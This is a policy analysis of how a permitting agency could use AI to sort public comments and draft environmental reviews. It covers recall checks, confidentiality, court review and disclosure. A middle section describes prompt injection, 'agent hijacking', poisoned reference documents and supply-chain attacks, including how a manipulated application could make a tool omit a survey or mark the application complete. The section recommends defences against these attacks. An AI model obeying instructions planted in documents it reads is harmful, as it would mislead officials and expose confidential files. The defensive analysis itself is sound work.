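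Overall recall is an average weighted by each group's number of points, so small groups hardly affect it. If the tool had missed all 30 Tribal points, overall recall would still have been about 91%.

With only 30 points, the true recall for Tribal letters could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%, and the range is wider if most of the points come from a few letters. Even 58% is far below 95%, so the agency doesn't need a more exact figure before it acts. If the 30 points come from eight letters, a specialist can read all eight in a morning. Staff should then find out why the tool missed so many points, and add a category or change the instructions if that would help.

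The agency usually doesn't know a commenter's race or income and shouldn't guess them from a name. It can check for bias using features it already has, such as the comment's language and length, whether it came from an organisation, whether it supports the project, and whether it arrived online, on paper or as spoken testimony.

### Reading whole letters and finding what fits nowhere

A specialist should also read a random sample of letters in full before seeing the tool's output. In Najera and colleagues' study, the person labelling comments changed 21 of 40 labels after seeing the models' suggestions, so a specialist who sees the tool's output first may miss things she would have noticed on her own. The agency should sample each group separately, because if 60 of 5,000 letters come from Tribal members, a random sample of 300 will contain only about three or four of those letters.

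The tool also needs a label for concerns that fit no category, and staff should compare how often the tool and the specialists use it. A gap like Consult's, where the tool used it 47 times and specialists 793 times, suggests that the tool is putting unfamiliar concerns into familiar categories or not recording them. One of Munikoti's example prompts labels quotations that fit no category "Not Applicable", which sounds like permission to ignore them. "Needs a specialist" would be better, and someone with authority to add categories should read everything under it.

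Staff can also run a second model and read the comments on which the two disagree, as Najera and colleagues recommend. This helps staff find comments that can be read in several ways. It won't reveal a point that both models missed, so staff still need the random sample.

Finally, the agency can let people see how it summarised their comments. Each person would receive a reference number and could use it to look up the points the agency recorded, the subject it assigned to each and, later, its reply. Anyone who found a mistake could point to the sentence the summary missed. People who wrote on paper should get the same information by post or telephone. The agency would need to share the summaries before it finished its analysis. A campaign might send thousands of corrections, so staff should group those by argument too.

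Most of PermitAI's public tools are not yet available, so the rancher could not use them to check how the agency had filed her letter. If she learned that it was under "traffic", she would probably call the same day to correct it.

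## Protecting confidential files and resisting manipulated applications

A system that shows the rancher how the agency summarised her letter must not also show her the archaeologist's map of a nearby burial ground. A permit file mixes papers that anyone may read with papers that could do harm outside the agency. For the solar farm, the confidential papers might include:

- the developer's financing, equipment prices and unpublished designs;
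- drawings of the substation's fences, cameras and control systems;
- residents' addresses, and sometimes details of their health;
- places where a Tribe buries its dead or holds ceremonies;
- the exact positions of tortoise burrows and rare cacti, which collectors could raid.

US law already protects some of the information in permit files. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, and the National Historic Preservation Act requires agencies to withhold the location of a historic site if disclosure could lead to damage. Some leaks are much harder to repair than others. Once looters know where a burial ground is, an agency can't undo the leak the way it can by changing a substation's passwords.

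### Following one survey through the tool

Suppose the archaeologist uploads a 60-page survey that includes the map. The software splits the survey into searchable passages, sends some of them to a language model, puts the answer in a draft and stores the whole exchange in a log. If the agency restricts access only to the original PDF, it leaves the other four copies unprotected.

| Point | What could go wrong | Safeguard |
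|---|---|---|
| Upload | The survey goes into a shared library or an unapproved tool | Approved tools only; the software refuses a file without a confidentiality label |
| Storage | Someone outside the review opens it | Approved hosting, encryption, and access by case and role |
| Retrieval | An engineer's search returns a passage from a survey she may not open | A permission check on every passage before the model receives it |
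| Model provider | The company keeps the text or trains a model on it | A contract that bans training and limits how long the company keeps the text |
| Output | A public draft gives away the location | The archaeologist checks the draft before release |
| Logs and leftovers | Copies stay readable for years | The same access limits as the survey, and a deletion date that covers backups |

Access by case and role means a person can open a document only if she works on that review and her job requires it. The software has to apply this limit before the search results reach the model. If the model receives the burial-ground passage with an instruction to keep it secret, confidentiality depends on the model following that instruction every time.

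The ban on training matters because deleting a file later doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. An agency can't easily check whether a company is following the ban. For the few most sensitive documents, the agency might run a model on its own computers or keep the documents out of the tool altogether.

Confidential locations in AI outputs are difficult to detect automatically. The sentence "Moving the access road 300 metres east avoids a burial ground beside the spring" contains no coordinates, but anyone with a map could find the place. Even a citation can reveal a site if the survey's title names the location. The internal draft should keep the full citation so that specialists can check it, while the public copy should refer only to a confidential survey.

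The NRC's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, by Flanders, lists encryption, access controls, monitoring, staff training and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, as protections against these risks. The Gordian demonstration did not need most of these measures because it used public documents. A planned pilot with participants' own safety analyses would need a secure operating environment, according to Nuclear News, so the demonstration's one-day drafting time may not hold for those files.

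### When staff use a public chatbot

None of these safeguards helps if an employee copies the file into a tool the agency doesn't control. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary staff member at the NSW Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet held information on 2,031 people in a housing programme, including names, addresses, dates of birth and some health details. The agency's own account, *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, reports no evidence that anyone else has obtained the data. The agency didn't announce the breach until October, according to GovTech Review's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025).

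The agency has since blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools and limited manual downloads from its main systems. The download limit may be more useful, because an employee who can't export 12,000 rows can't paste them into a chatbot at home.

Senior officials can make the same mistake. Politico's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026) reports, citing four officials, that the acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) put sensitive contracting documents into public ChatGPT and triggered several automatic warnings. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* reports CISA's reply that he had used ChatGPT under an authorised temporary exception and that the agency blocks the service by default. Senator Grassley (2026) then wrote to ask whether the allegations were accurate and whether anyone had asked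 OpenAI to remove the documents. Politico's and CISA's accounts could both be true, because an official can have permission to use a tool and still give it the wrong file. Exceptions should therefore specify both who may use the tool and which documents they may give it.

Blocking public tools works better if staff have a good alternative. In the Dutch city of Eindhoven, employees put personal data into public AI tools. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) attributes this to ignorance and convenience rather than malice. An archaeologist who has to wait three weeks for access to the approved tool will be tempted to use a public one on her phone.

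### Treating applications as evidence

Confidentiality rules protect the people who supply documents, but the agency also needs protection from some of those people, because nearly everyone who writes to it wants a particular result. The developer wants a permit, and some neighbours want a refusal. A hydrologist knows this when she reads that the applicant's consultant considers the effect on wells "minor". The AI tool should keep the attribution and write "the applicant's consultant considers the effect minor", so that readers don't mistake an opinion for a finding.

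Prompt injection is a more deliberate problem, in which someone places text in a document so that an AI system reading it treats the text as an instruction. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls it "agent hijacking" when the target is an AI agent. Someone could use it to make a tool leave out an unfavourable survey or report that an application is complete. That person needs no access to the agency's computers, because the agency feeds the document to the tool.

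David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains why filtering can't fully solve this. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which published the article in December 2025. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into a web form. Programmers learned to send the commands and the form's contents separately, so the database could never run the contents as a command. But a language model receives the agency's instructions and the applicant's report together, as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to give priority to the agency's instructions, but they can't guarantee it always will.

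A filter that looks for suspicious phrases has a further weakness, because an instruction can be reworded in endless ways. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports that NIST has also warned of significant limits in the defences against attacks on AI.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once. Each model faced an average of roughly 19,000 attempts, far more than one applicant is likely to make, so the result doesn't show how often a single manipulated application would succeed. But some attacks worked across several models and tasks, so an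 attacker might be able to reuse an existing one.

The models also differed sharply in how often they failed, so an agency can lower its risk by choosing carefully. Marking which text comes from outside helps too. These measures are worth having even though they are imperfect, but the agency shouldn't rely on them alone. Suppose that a filter stops 99% of manipulated documents and that each has the same independent chance of getting through. If *n* of them arrive, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

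1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 20 documents this is about 18%, and with 300, which one letter campaign could supply, it is about 95%.

Official standards for agents are still some way off. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on agent security in March 2026. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to language models and agents (*SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, 2026). In the outline in NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), the volume on agents comes last, and the series is due to be finished in 2027.

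### Limiting what a manipulated document can do

Since some attacks will succeed, David C recommends focusing on what the tool can do afterwards. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a trusted assistant that an outsider tricks into using its authority on his behalf. He discusses a simple rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. The solar developer can't open other companies' files, send email from a BLM address or mark his own application complete, so a tool reading his groundwater report shouldn't be able to either.

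For the solar farm, this leads to several defences:

- **Separate the documents.** The tool reads each submission on its own, in a marked field. A manipulated letter can then spoil its own summary but not the rancher's.
- **Restrict the tool.** While it reads outside text, it has no email, no web access and no way to alter its own log. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so the model can't talk its way round them.
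- **Keep decisions elsewhere.** The tool saves text in a drafts folder. Officials change an application's status and issue decisions in another system, where the tool has no account.
- **Compare the output with the original.** Software checks the text it extracted from a file against what a person can see on the page, and shows a specialist any difference.
- **Watch for failed attempts.** Attackers usually have to refine their methods, so a tool that repeatedly requests forbidden actions while reading one applicant's file should stop and alert a person.

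It is hard to keep letters separate throughout the work. When CommentNEPA summarises a whole category of concerns, text from one manipulated letter could affect the entire summary. The hydrologist can test for this by removing the suspicious letter and running the summary again. If the new summary mentions the rancher's well, something in the letter had kept it out.

A difference between the extracted text and the visible page often has an innocent cause. Many PDFs contain descriptions of images for blind readers, and scanning software misreads words. The agency should keep the original file and ask the applicant about the difference before accusing anyone.

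Even with all five defences, the AI's summary of a manipulated report can be misleading. Only someone who reads the report will notice, which is another reason for the hydrologist to open the sources behind important conclusions. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model. A system that rejects applications automatically would be an example.

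### How much access to give an agent

An agent that can open more files can write a better draft, because it can notice that two surveys disagree or find a similar project in another office. The same access increases the damage if a document hijacks it:

| What the agent can reach | What the draft may gain | The worst a manipulated document could cause |
|---|---|---|
| One report | An accurate summary of that report | A false summary of that report |
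| The solar farm's whole file | Warnings about conflicting evidence | False statements in other chapters; the burial ground's location in a public draft |
| Every file in the office | Useful text from similar projects | Another developer's secrets in the draft |
| Every file, the web and email | Newer studies; automatic requests for missing papers | Disclosure outside the agency before anyone reads the draft |

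The size of the gain is uncertain, because the agents and retrieval systems compared in DraftNEPABench differed in much more than access.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Read strictly, this advice would rule out using an agent for any chapter that draws on the burial-ground survey. The agencies ask organisations to prioritise containing risk and being able to reverse mistakes, and they expect some loss of efficiency as a result.

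In one of the agencies' examples, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it access to email, contracts and financial systems, but reviews those permissions only once. An attacker later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under the agent's name. In a permit office, the minor tool might be an add-on that schedules public meetings. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and the least access its task requires, with permissions that expire when the task ends.

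An agency that still wants the better drafts can split the work between two AI agents. One searches public sources and can't open the solar farm's file. The other drafts from the file and has no web access or email. A specialist passes useful studies to the drafting agent and reads any search request it sends back, since a request for "burials near the north spring" would reveal where the burials are. This takes more of her time, so it makes sense mainly for chapters with confidential evidence.

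### Suppliers and model changes

An agency also depends on companies whose software it can't inspect. According to Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), NIST's 2025 guidelines describe three kinds of attack on generative AI. One is the supply-chain attack, which reaches a model through third-party components. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn, for example, that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of real ones, and recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions and blocking everything else.

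A supplier can also weaken security unintentionally by changing the model. CAISI found that more capable models were not uniformly harder to hijack, so an update could improve the tool's writing while making it easier to manipulate. The agency should therefore include some manipulated documents in its repeat tests and go back to the old version if the new one does worse.

The supplier could also go bankrupt, end the service or fall out with the government. Suppose this happens halfway through a comment period, with 5,000 letters still to sort. At five minutes each, sorting them by hand would take about 417 hours, or about 15 weeks for one hydrologist who has 28 hours a week for the task. The agency can prepare by keeping its own copies of the documents, instructions, test cases and logs in ordinary formats, and by testing a second supplier's model in advance. It should practise the switch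 at least once, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another.

### Poisoned reference documents

A poisoned reference document is a false or altered document in the collection that a tool searches. It may contain no instructions, so defences against prompt injection won't catch it. If someone adds a forged study reporting that solar farms in the region never affect wells, the tool can quote it accurately, with a correct page number, in every later review.

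Manipulated material can easily reach an AI tool through past reviews, because they already contain studies that applicants paid for. Spending even two minutes on each of PermitAI's 140,000 documents would take about 4,700 hours, so the agency can concentrate on new additions instead. A specialist should approve each addition, and the record should show who supplied it and whether the agency ever accepted its findings. The NRC's plan includes automatic alerts for anomalies in its data, which could flag a study whose measurements differ greatly from those in neighbouring studies. That study may be the only correct one, so an alert should lead to a closer reading, not automatic removal.

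Software can calculate a digital fingerprint for each approved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This reveals later tampering but doesn't help if a file was false when it arrived. To trace the effects of a false file, the agency needs to know where the tool has used each document. On the day someone discovers that a well study is a forgery, staff should be able to list every draft that relied on it and send each draft back to the hydrologist who accepted it.

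## Recording and disclosing AI's part so that a decision can be defended

Staff can list the drafts that relied on a forged well study only if the tool recorded which sources it used. The agency's lawyers need the same record if the rancher or the developer challenges the decision in court. A judge will want to know how the agency concluded that the solar farm would not harm nearby wells. By then the hydrologist may have retired, and the supplier may have replaced the model. Beveridge & Diamond advise companies to make sure agencies document any use of AI on their projects.

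### How a court reviews a permit

People who think an agency has violated NEPA usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions. The judge normally decides the case without a trial, by reading the administrative record (the documents the agency had before it when it decided), and generally ignores explanations the agency gives later. If the hydrologist had a good reason for trusting a well survey but never wrote it down, the reason is of little use in court.

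The judge asks whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". The usual test comes from *State Farm*, a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's withdrawal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. The agency had not considered keeping the airbag requirement alone. The Court listed four ways in which a decision can fail, and Ascher and Lewis point out that they resemble the known faults of language models. For the solar farm, the faults might look like this:

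| Ground in *State Farm* | How an AI tool could cause it |
|---|---|
| The agency relied on a factor that Congress did not want it to consider | A sorting tool gives less weight to letters with poor spelling |
| It ignored an important part of the problem | A comment summary leaves out the rancher's well, and the study never mentions it |
| Its explanation contradicts the evidence | A draft reports no tortoises, although a survey found twenty |
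| Its explanation is too implausible to be a matter of expertise | A draft predicts that pumping groundwater will raise the water table |

Judges have become more deferential on environmental reviews since May 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The Court held that the impact statement for a planned 88-mile crude oil railway in Utah did not have to cover the extra drilling and refining that the line might encourage. *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026) explains that courts owe agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of an impact statement. The Court added that a flaw in the statement doesn't necessarily cancel the permit, unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a fuller study.

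Agencies still have reason to document their decisions thoroughly. Tyler Welti, a lawyer for companies that seek permits, says in Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* that the risk from NEPA claims is lower now but that agencies "still need to explain themselves". A federal court in Massachusetts has since overturned a freeze on wind-energy permits, partly because the agencies gave no reasoned explanation for it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes*.

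Deference also requires that somebody made a choice. If the hydrologist wrote that she studied wells within one mile because the aquifer is shallow and drains away from the ranch, a judge will probably accept that limit. But if the drafting tool copied the limit from the developer's study, the file contains no judgement for the court to defer to. The rancher's lawyer would still have to show that the limit was copied, and may not be able to do so without a record of who set it.

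### The duty to explain a model

Courts were reviewing the use of computer models long before language models existed. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered EPA's use of computer forecasts in setting emission limits for coal power stations. It allowed the forecasts but required the agency to show the public the assumptions and data, admit uncertainties, and keep responsibility for the decision "with the agency rather than the computer". Agencies must also defend any part of a model that somebody challenges.

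Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency using a language model to write rules therefore has to explain how it chose the model, what prompts it used, how it checked the outputs and why it considers them reliable. This was easier in 1981, when EPA could publish the equations behind its forecasts. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the US trade union federation, expects the "black box" to trouble judges who have to trace how an agency got from its evidence to its decision. She spoke at a panel described in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*.

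How serious this is depends on the task. If a biologist has checked a sentence against the survey it is based on and agrees with the sentence, the agency can defend it by producing the survey, and how the model came to write it hardly matters. But if the tool ranked 300 studies and she read only the top 20, the ranking determined what she saw, and no document explains why the 21st study ranked lower. The agency would then have to defend the tool itself with test results, including how often it ranks an important study too low.

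### Does the law require a person to do the thinking?

Ascher and Lewis go further and argue that the APA requires substantive human involvement, however good the AI's text may be. An agency must disclose its reasons for acting, and it may make a rule only after "consideration" of public submissions. The Supreme Court has also required agencies to examine the relevant data and connect it to their decision. Ascher and Lewis infer that Congress expected agencies to reason through a problem, so an official who merely approves a machine's answer has not done what the law requires. They give the DOGE proposal's 12-minute reviews as an example. A court might also find the written explanation "contrived", meaning it was not the real reason for the decision.

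Their best support on public comments is another D.C. Circuit case, *National Small Shipments Traffic Conference v. ICC* (1984). The court warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the decision-maker's duty to consider comments. Relying on a machine's summary that distorts the comments presumably may breach it too. An official who reads that the public raised "traffic and visual concerns" has not considered the rancher's well, even if her letter is in the file.

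There are several weak points, some of which Ascher and Lewis acknowledge:

- The quoted cases concern human staff and older computer models. No court has yet held that "consideration" means consideration by a person.
- The D.C. Circuit wrote that skewed summaries "may" breach the duty, and Ascher and Lewis admit that the limits of this rule are unclear.
- Judges are reluctant to ask how officials think. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) that courts should not probe an official's mental processes, so they rarely ask how long she spent reading.
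- The argument concerns national rules. The APA's procedures for rulemaking don't apply to a permit for one solar farm, although the arbitrary-and-capricious test does.
- Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional. They leave open how it applies to an agency whose staff do substantial work on the AI's output.

They also suggest that a sycophantic model might count as a decision-maker with a closed mind, because it can't question the premises of its prompt. This seems their least promising point, because by their own account nobody has ever met the legal standard for a closed mind, and the agency could reply that an official with an open mind made the decision.

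In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese defends wider use of AI. He thinks relying on a well-tested tool is almost certainly not inherently unlawful, even, in theory, to help make policy. If tests show that a tool does a job better than people, he thinks deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary. But he would not let an agency base a rule on a chatbot's answer. When he asked ChatGPT about the national limit for ozone, its confident answer was to lower the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. He argues that EPA could not cite that answer as its reason, because EPA sets essentially one such limit per pollutant and nobody can measure how often the chatbot is right about it.

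The two sides agree more than they first appear to, and both rely on the 1981 sentence about the computer. They would differ over a comment sorter that tests show to be more reliable than two human readers. On Coglianese's view, the tests could justify letting it sort the letters alone, but Ascher and Lewis think that might well be unlawful unless people also review the comments independently. Both views would have a person decide whether a loss of tortoise habitat is significant, because that is as much a one-off judgement as the ozone limit. An agency can defend such conclusions under either view if its specialists write them and it can show that they did.

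### What courts have decided so far

By early December 2026, no US court appears to have upheld or overturned a permit or a regulation because of how an agency used AI. The closest ruling is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), in which Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled on the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. DOGE staff had given ChatGPT descriptions of grants and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They wanted answers of under 120 characters, according to Government Executive. DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants on this basis. One was for a whaling museum that ChatGPT had flagged for planning an "inclusive" visitor experience.

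The government argued that ChatGPT had only supplied context. McMahon replied that there was "no distinction to be drawn" between the government and ChatGPT, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. She found no evidence of meaningful review. The government could not name one grant that the DOGE employee had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. She permanently barred the government from carrying out the cancellations, and the endowment has begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

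The ruling makes it hard for an agency to blame its software, but it doesn't settle how judges will treat an AI-drafted impact statement. McMahon ruled for the grant recipients on the grounds of freedom of speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority, and careful human review would not have fixed any of those problems. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, sees the ruling as support for his advice to use language models only where officials can check the work.

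Ascher also notes that the exchange with ChatGPT gave the court unusually direct evidence of the government's motive. Some agency lawyers may conclude that keeping no prompts is safer. That would hurt an agency whose specialists did their jobs, even though it would protect one with something to hide. If a hydrologist rejected six of the tool's forty statements and wrote down why, her record of those rejections is the best available proof that she reviewed the rest.

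A second ruling, from late summer 2026, went against the Department of Health and Human Services. A federal judge found that its teenage pregnancy policy relied on citations to studies that don't exist, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) attributes the citations to AI. If a permitting agency bases a finding on an invented tortoise survey, the finding lacks evidence whether a person or an AI invented the survey.

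### AI text as expert evidence

In *Using AI in NEPA Review*, Saren (2025) asks whether a court should treat an AI-written impact statement as the agency's own judgement or as expert evidence. She proposes that judges decide legal questions for themselves and examine technical reliability under the *Daubert* test, which trial judges use to decide whether an expert may testify. They ask whether the expert's method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it.

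The proposal would reward agencies that test their tools. A BLM office that had measured how often its drafting tool omits a well, for example, could answer the question about errors with a number. But *Daubert* governs evidence at trials, and courts usually review permits without one. The proposal also conflicts somewhat with *Seven County*, under which judges should interfere less with technical choices. Saren expects courts to defer less, citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended deference to agencies on the meaning of statutes, but that decision left deference on technical findings largely intact. An agency could still use the *Daubert* questions as an internal checklist, since a tool that fails them is a poor basis for a permit even if no court applies them.

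### Why agencies may not know how their tools work

An agency can't disclose information that its supplier withholds. In Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem blame this problem on the way the government buys software. Agencies must, wherever possible, buy commercial products through a fast route in the Federal Acquisition Regulation called Part 12. Part 12 treats the government as an ordinary customer, so a supplier need not offer it rights that other customers don't get. In practice, an agency can't insist on seeing training data, model weights (the numbers that determine what a model produces) or audit logs.

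White House memorandums have asked agencies to add terms about AI to their contracts, but the terms bind suppliers only if the contract includes them. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a clause that would bind suppliers directly, and technology companies objected that it threatened their intellectual property. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to buy AI for important decisions under Part 15, a slower procedure that lets them negotiate terms on training and auditing.

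An agency should not treat an AI tool as a routine purchase, but it doesn't need a full list of the training data. Such a list would run to billions of pages, and a judge couldn't use it to find out why a draft omitted one well. The most useful evidence is the agency's own record of the documents it supplied, the prompt, the output and its test results. CommentNEPA's database already holds most of this, and an agency that keeps its own log doesn't need the supplier's. The agency does need the supplier to identify the exact model version, and if a supplier refuses, buying under Part 15 is worth the delay.

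Training data matters more when a tool ranks people or places and nobody can check each result. Goodwin and Salem cite a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women. For a tool that ranks sites for inspection, an agency should negotiate for the training data or choose another tool.

### Which AI material an agency must keep

The word "record" has a separate meaning under the Federal Records Act, which determines what agencies must keep and when they may destroy it. The National Archives sent agencies guidance on AI with its *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (2026), dated 21 August. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that more than 3.4 million people in government were by then using AI under federal purchasing deals. Keeping every query they typed would be expensive and of little use.

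The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* states that using AI does not by itself create a federal record. What matters is how staff use the material, including whether they rely on it for a decision, share it or put it into an agency system. Applied to the groundwater section, the guidance would probably work like this:

| Material | Federal record? | When the agency may destroy it |
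|---|---|---|
| A question the hydrologist asked, with an answer she never used | Probably not | At any time |
| A log that the system keeps automatically and nobody uses | Not for that reason alone | At any time, unless someone uses it officially |
| An AI summary of comments that she shared with colleagues | Probably yes | When the schedule for that type of document allows |
| An AI draft saved in the agency's system and then rewritten | Probably yes | Possibly as soon as the next version exists |
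| A commercial model such as ChatGPT or Gemini | No | Does not apply |

The fourth row is the most troubling for later review. Under the guidance, a record used to create another is "intermediary", and the agency may destroy it once the later record exists. Staff could therefore lawfully delete the draft that called the effect on wells "minor and temporary" as soon as the hydrologist finished her version. A later reviewer could then not tell whether she wrote that conclusion herself or kept it from the draft.

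The first row can also cause trouble in litigation. If a search returned a tortoise survey that nobody opened, the result is "unused", but it may be the most important evidence in a lawsuit about tortoises. The guidance covers only the Federal Records Act and expressly excludes the duty to preserve evidence for litigation. An agency should therefore set its own rule for permit files and keep prompts, search results and AI drafts until the deadline for lawsuits has passed and any lawsuit is over.

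An agency that keeps a draft doesn't always have to show it to a court. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that internal deliberations are generally not part of the administrative record. An agency could argue that an AI draft is such a deliberation. The argument would be weaker if an official had adopted the draft unchanged, because the draft would then contain the only reasons for the decision. If the agency wants a court to consider its specialist's review, it has to put some evidence of the review in the record.

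### Requests and lawsuits for information

One of the two main ways to ask an agency how it used AI is to submit a public comment. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher describes a comment that his organisation, Governing for Impact, sent to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) about a rule that would make some civil servants easier to dismiss. The organisation asked eleven questions about the product, the prompts, the outputs and the checks that staff performed. Ascher bases the request on older cases that require agencies to reveal the data and assumptions behind a rule. He concedes that these cases may not cover every use of AI, but he thinks an agency must at least give a reasoned reply to the request.

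The other way is a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Democracy Forward, an advocacy group, asked four agencies in June and July 2025 for records about AI in rulemaking. It sued them that October because they had not produced the records in time, according to Mintz's *AI Accountability and Governance in Focus*. The records it sought included OPM's emails about using AI to analyse comments on the same civil service rule (Democracy Forward, 2025). In their reply, OPM's *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026), the agencies denied everything they did not specifically admit.

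In March 2026, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports government whistleblowers, sent EPA a series of requests for information on whether it uses AI to help assess the safety of chemicals (National Law Review, *PEER Seeks Information on EPA's Use of AI*, 2026).

This route is often too slow for someone who wants to comment on a pending permit. PEER has also sued the Interior Department, BLM's parent department, over records about funding for the country's 250th anniversary. The case doesn't involve AI, but it shows how long a request can take. By law, an agency has 20 working days to decide on a request. PEER states in *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (2026) that it filed its requests on 25 February and had received no documents by 11 May. The National Park Service had put 53 other requests ahead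 of one of them and expected to start releasing documents around 3 August. A 90-day comment period that opened in February would have closed in May.

An agency can avoid most of these disputes by publishing a short account of how it used AI with the draft study. The rancher could then learn, in time to object, that a tool sorted her letter and which hydrologist read the result.

### Notice in Canada, the UK and the EU

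Other governments require more notice than the United States, but each rule has gaps that a solar-farm review could fall through:

| Place | Main duty | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Departments publish their impact assessments. For systems above the lowest impact level they also give plain-language notice, with more detail at the upper two levels | Tools that don't make or support a decision about a client, such as general research tools |
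| United Kingdom | Central departments publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly | Most local councils, which decide many planning applications |
| European Union | Users of listed high-risk systems tell people when the system makes or assists a decision about them | Environmental permits, which are not on the list, and companies, because the duty protects individuals |
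| United States | Agencies publish yearly inventories of AI uses | The individual study, since no government-wide rule requires a label on it |

Canada's directive is the most useful model for a permit office because it requires more notice when the possible harm is greater. At the upper levels, a department must describe how the system works and how it supports the decision, which is close to what the rancher would want to know. The British rule, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, provides a public description of each tool but no notice to the person whose case it affects, so a farmer would have to know the register exists and look up the tool.

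The EU's AI Act also requires a label on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An impact statement signed by a hydrologist could therefore appear without any mention of AI. That makes sense if she really reviewed it. But readers can't judge the quality of a review they don't know took place, and a signature after a 12-minute review might look the same to them as one after a thorough review.

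### Whether disclosure costs trust

Agencies may fear that disclosing AI use will make people distrust a sound decision, and the evidence suggests that it often does. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI, including professors, analysts and investment funds. The effect persisted across different wordings and whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further, however, when a third party revealed the use of AI.

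A lawsuit or an information request is likely to make a permit file public, so an agency can't assume its AI use will stay private. Disclosing that use early damages trust less than having it exposed later. These experiments didn't involve permits, and they tested whether people trust someone who uses AI, not whether that trust is deserved. People are right to trust an office less if it has barely checked its drafts.

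What the agency discloses also matters. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested reactions to a refused visa and to a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the reasons for the decision did more for trust than opening the algorithm to inspection, though the effects varied between the two cases. The rancher would probably gain little from a notice that "AI tools assisted in preparing this document". She could do much more with a sentence saying that software grouped the 5,000 letters, that a hydrologist read every letter about water, and that the discussion of her well is on page 212.

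### A model record entry

The agency can meet most of these demands with one entry for each section that AI helped to write. The example below is for the solar farm's groundwater section, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | AI described the aquifer and existing wells. The hydrologist wrote the conclusion |
| Tool and version | Drafting tool 2.3, with the supplier's exact model version and the search settings, run on 9 September |
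| Test results | The tool missed 3 of 150 wells in the agency's test files; link to the test report |
| Sources given | State well register; developer's groundwater study, paid for by the developer and limited to one mile; 41 letters about water |
| Known gaps | Two scanned letters unreadable; no measurements beyond one mile |
| Prompt | "Describe the aquifer and every well within three miles. Cite a page for each statement. Leave the conclusion blank." |
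| Output | First draft, saved unchanged with its digital fingerprint; 38 statements and 2 gap markers |
| What the specialist changed | Added the rancher's well, 1.5 miles from the site; corrected the depth of another well from 120 to 210 feet |
| Why | The rancher's letter was one of the unreadable scans; the hydrologist read the paper copy and measured the well on 18 August. The depth came from an outdated register |
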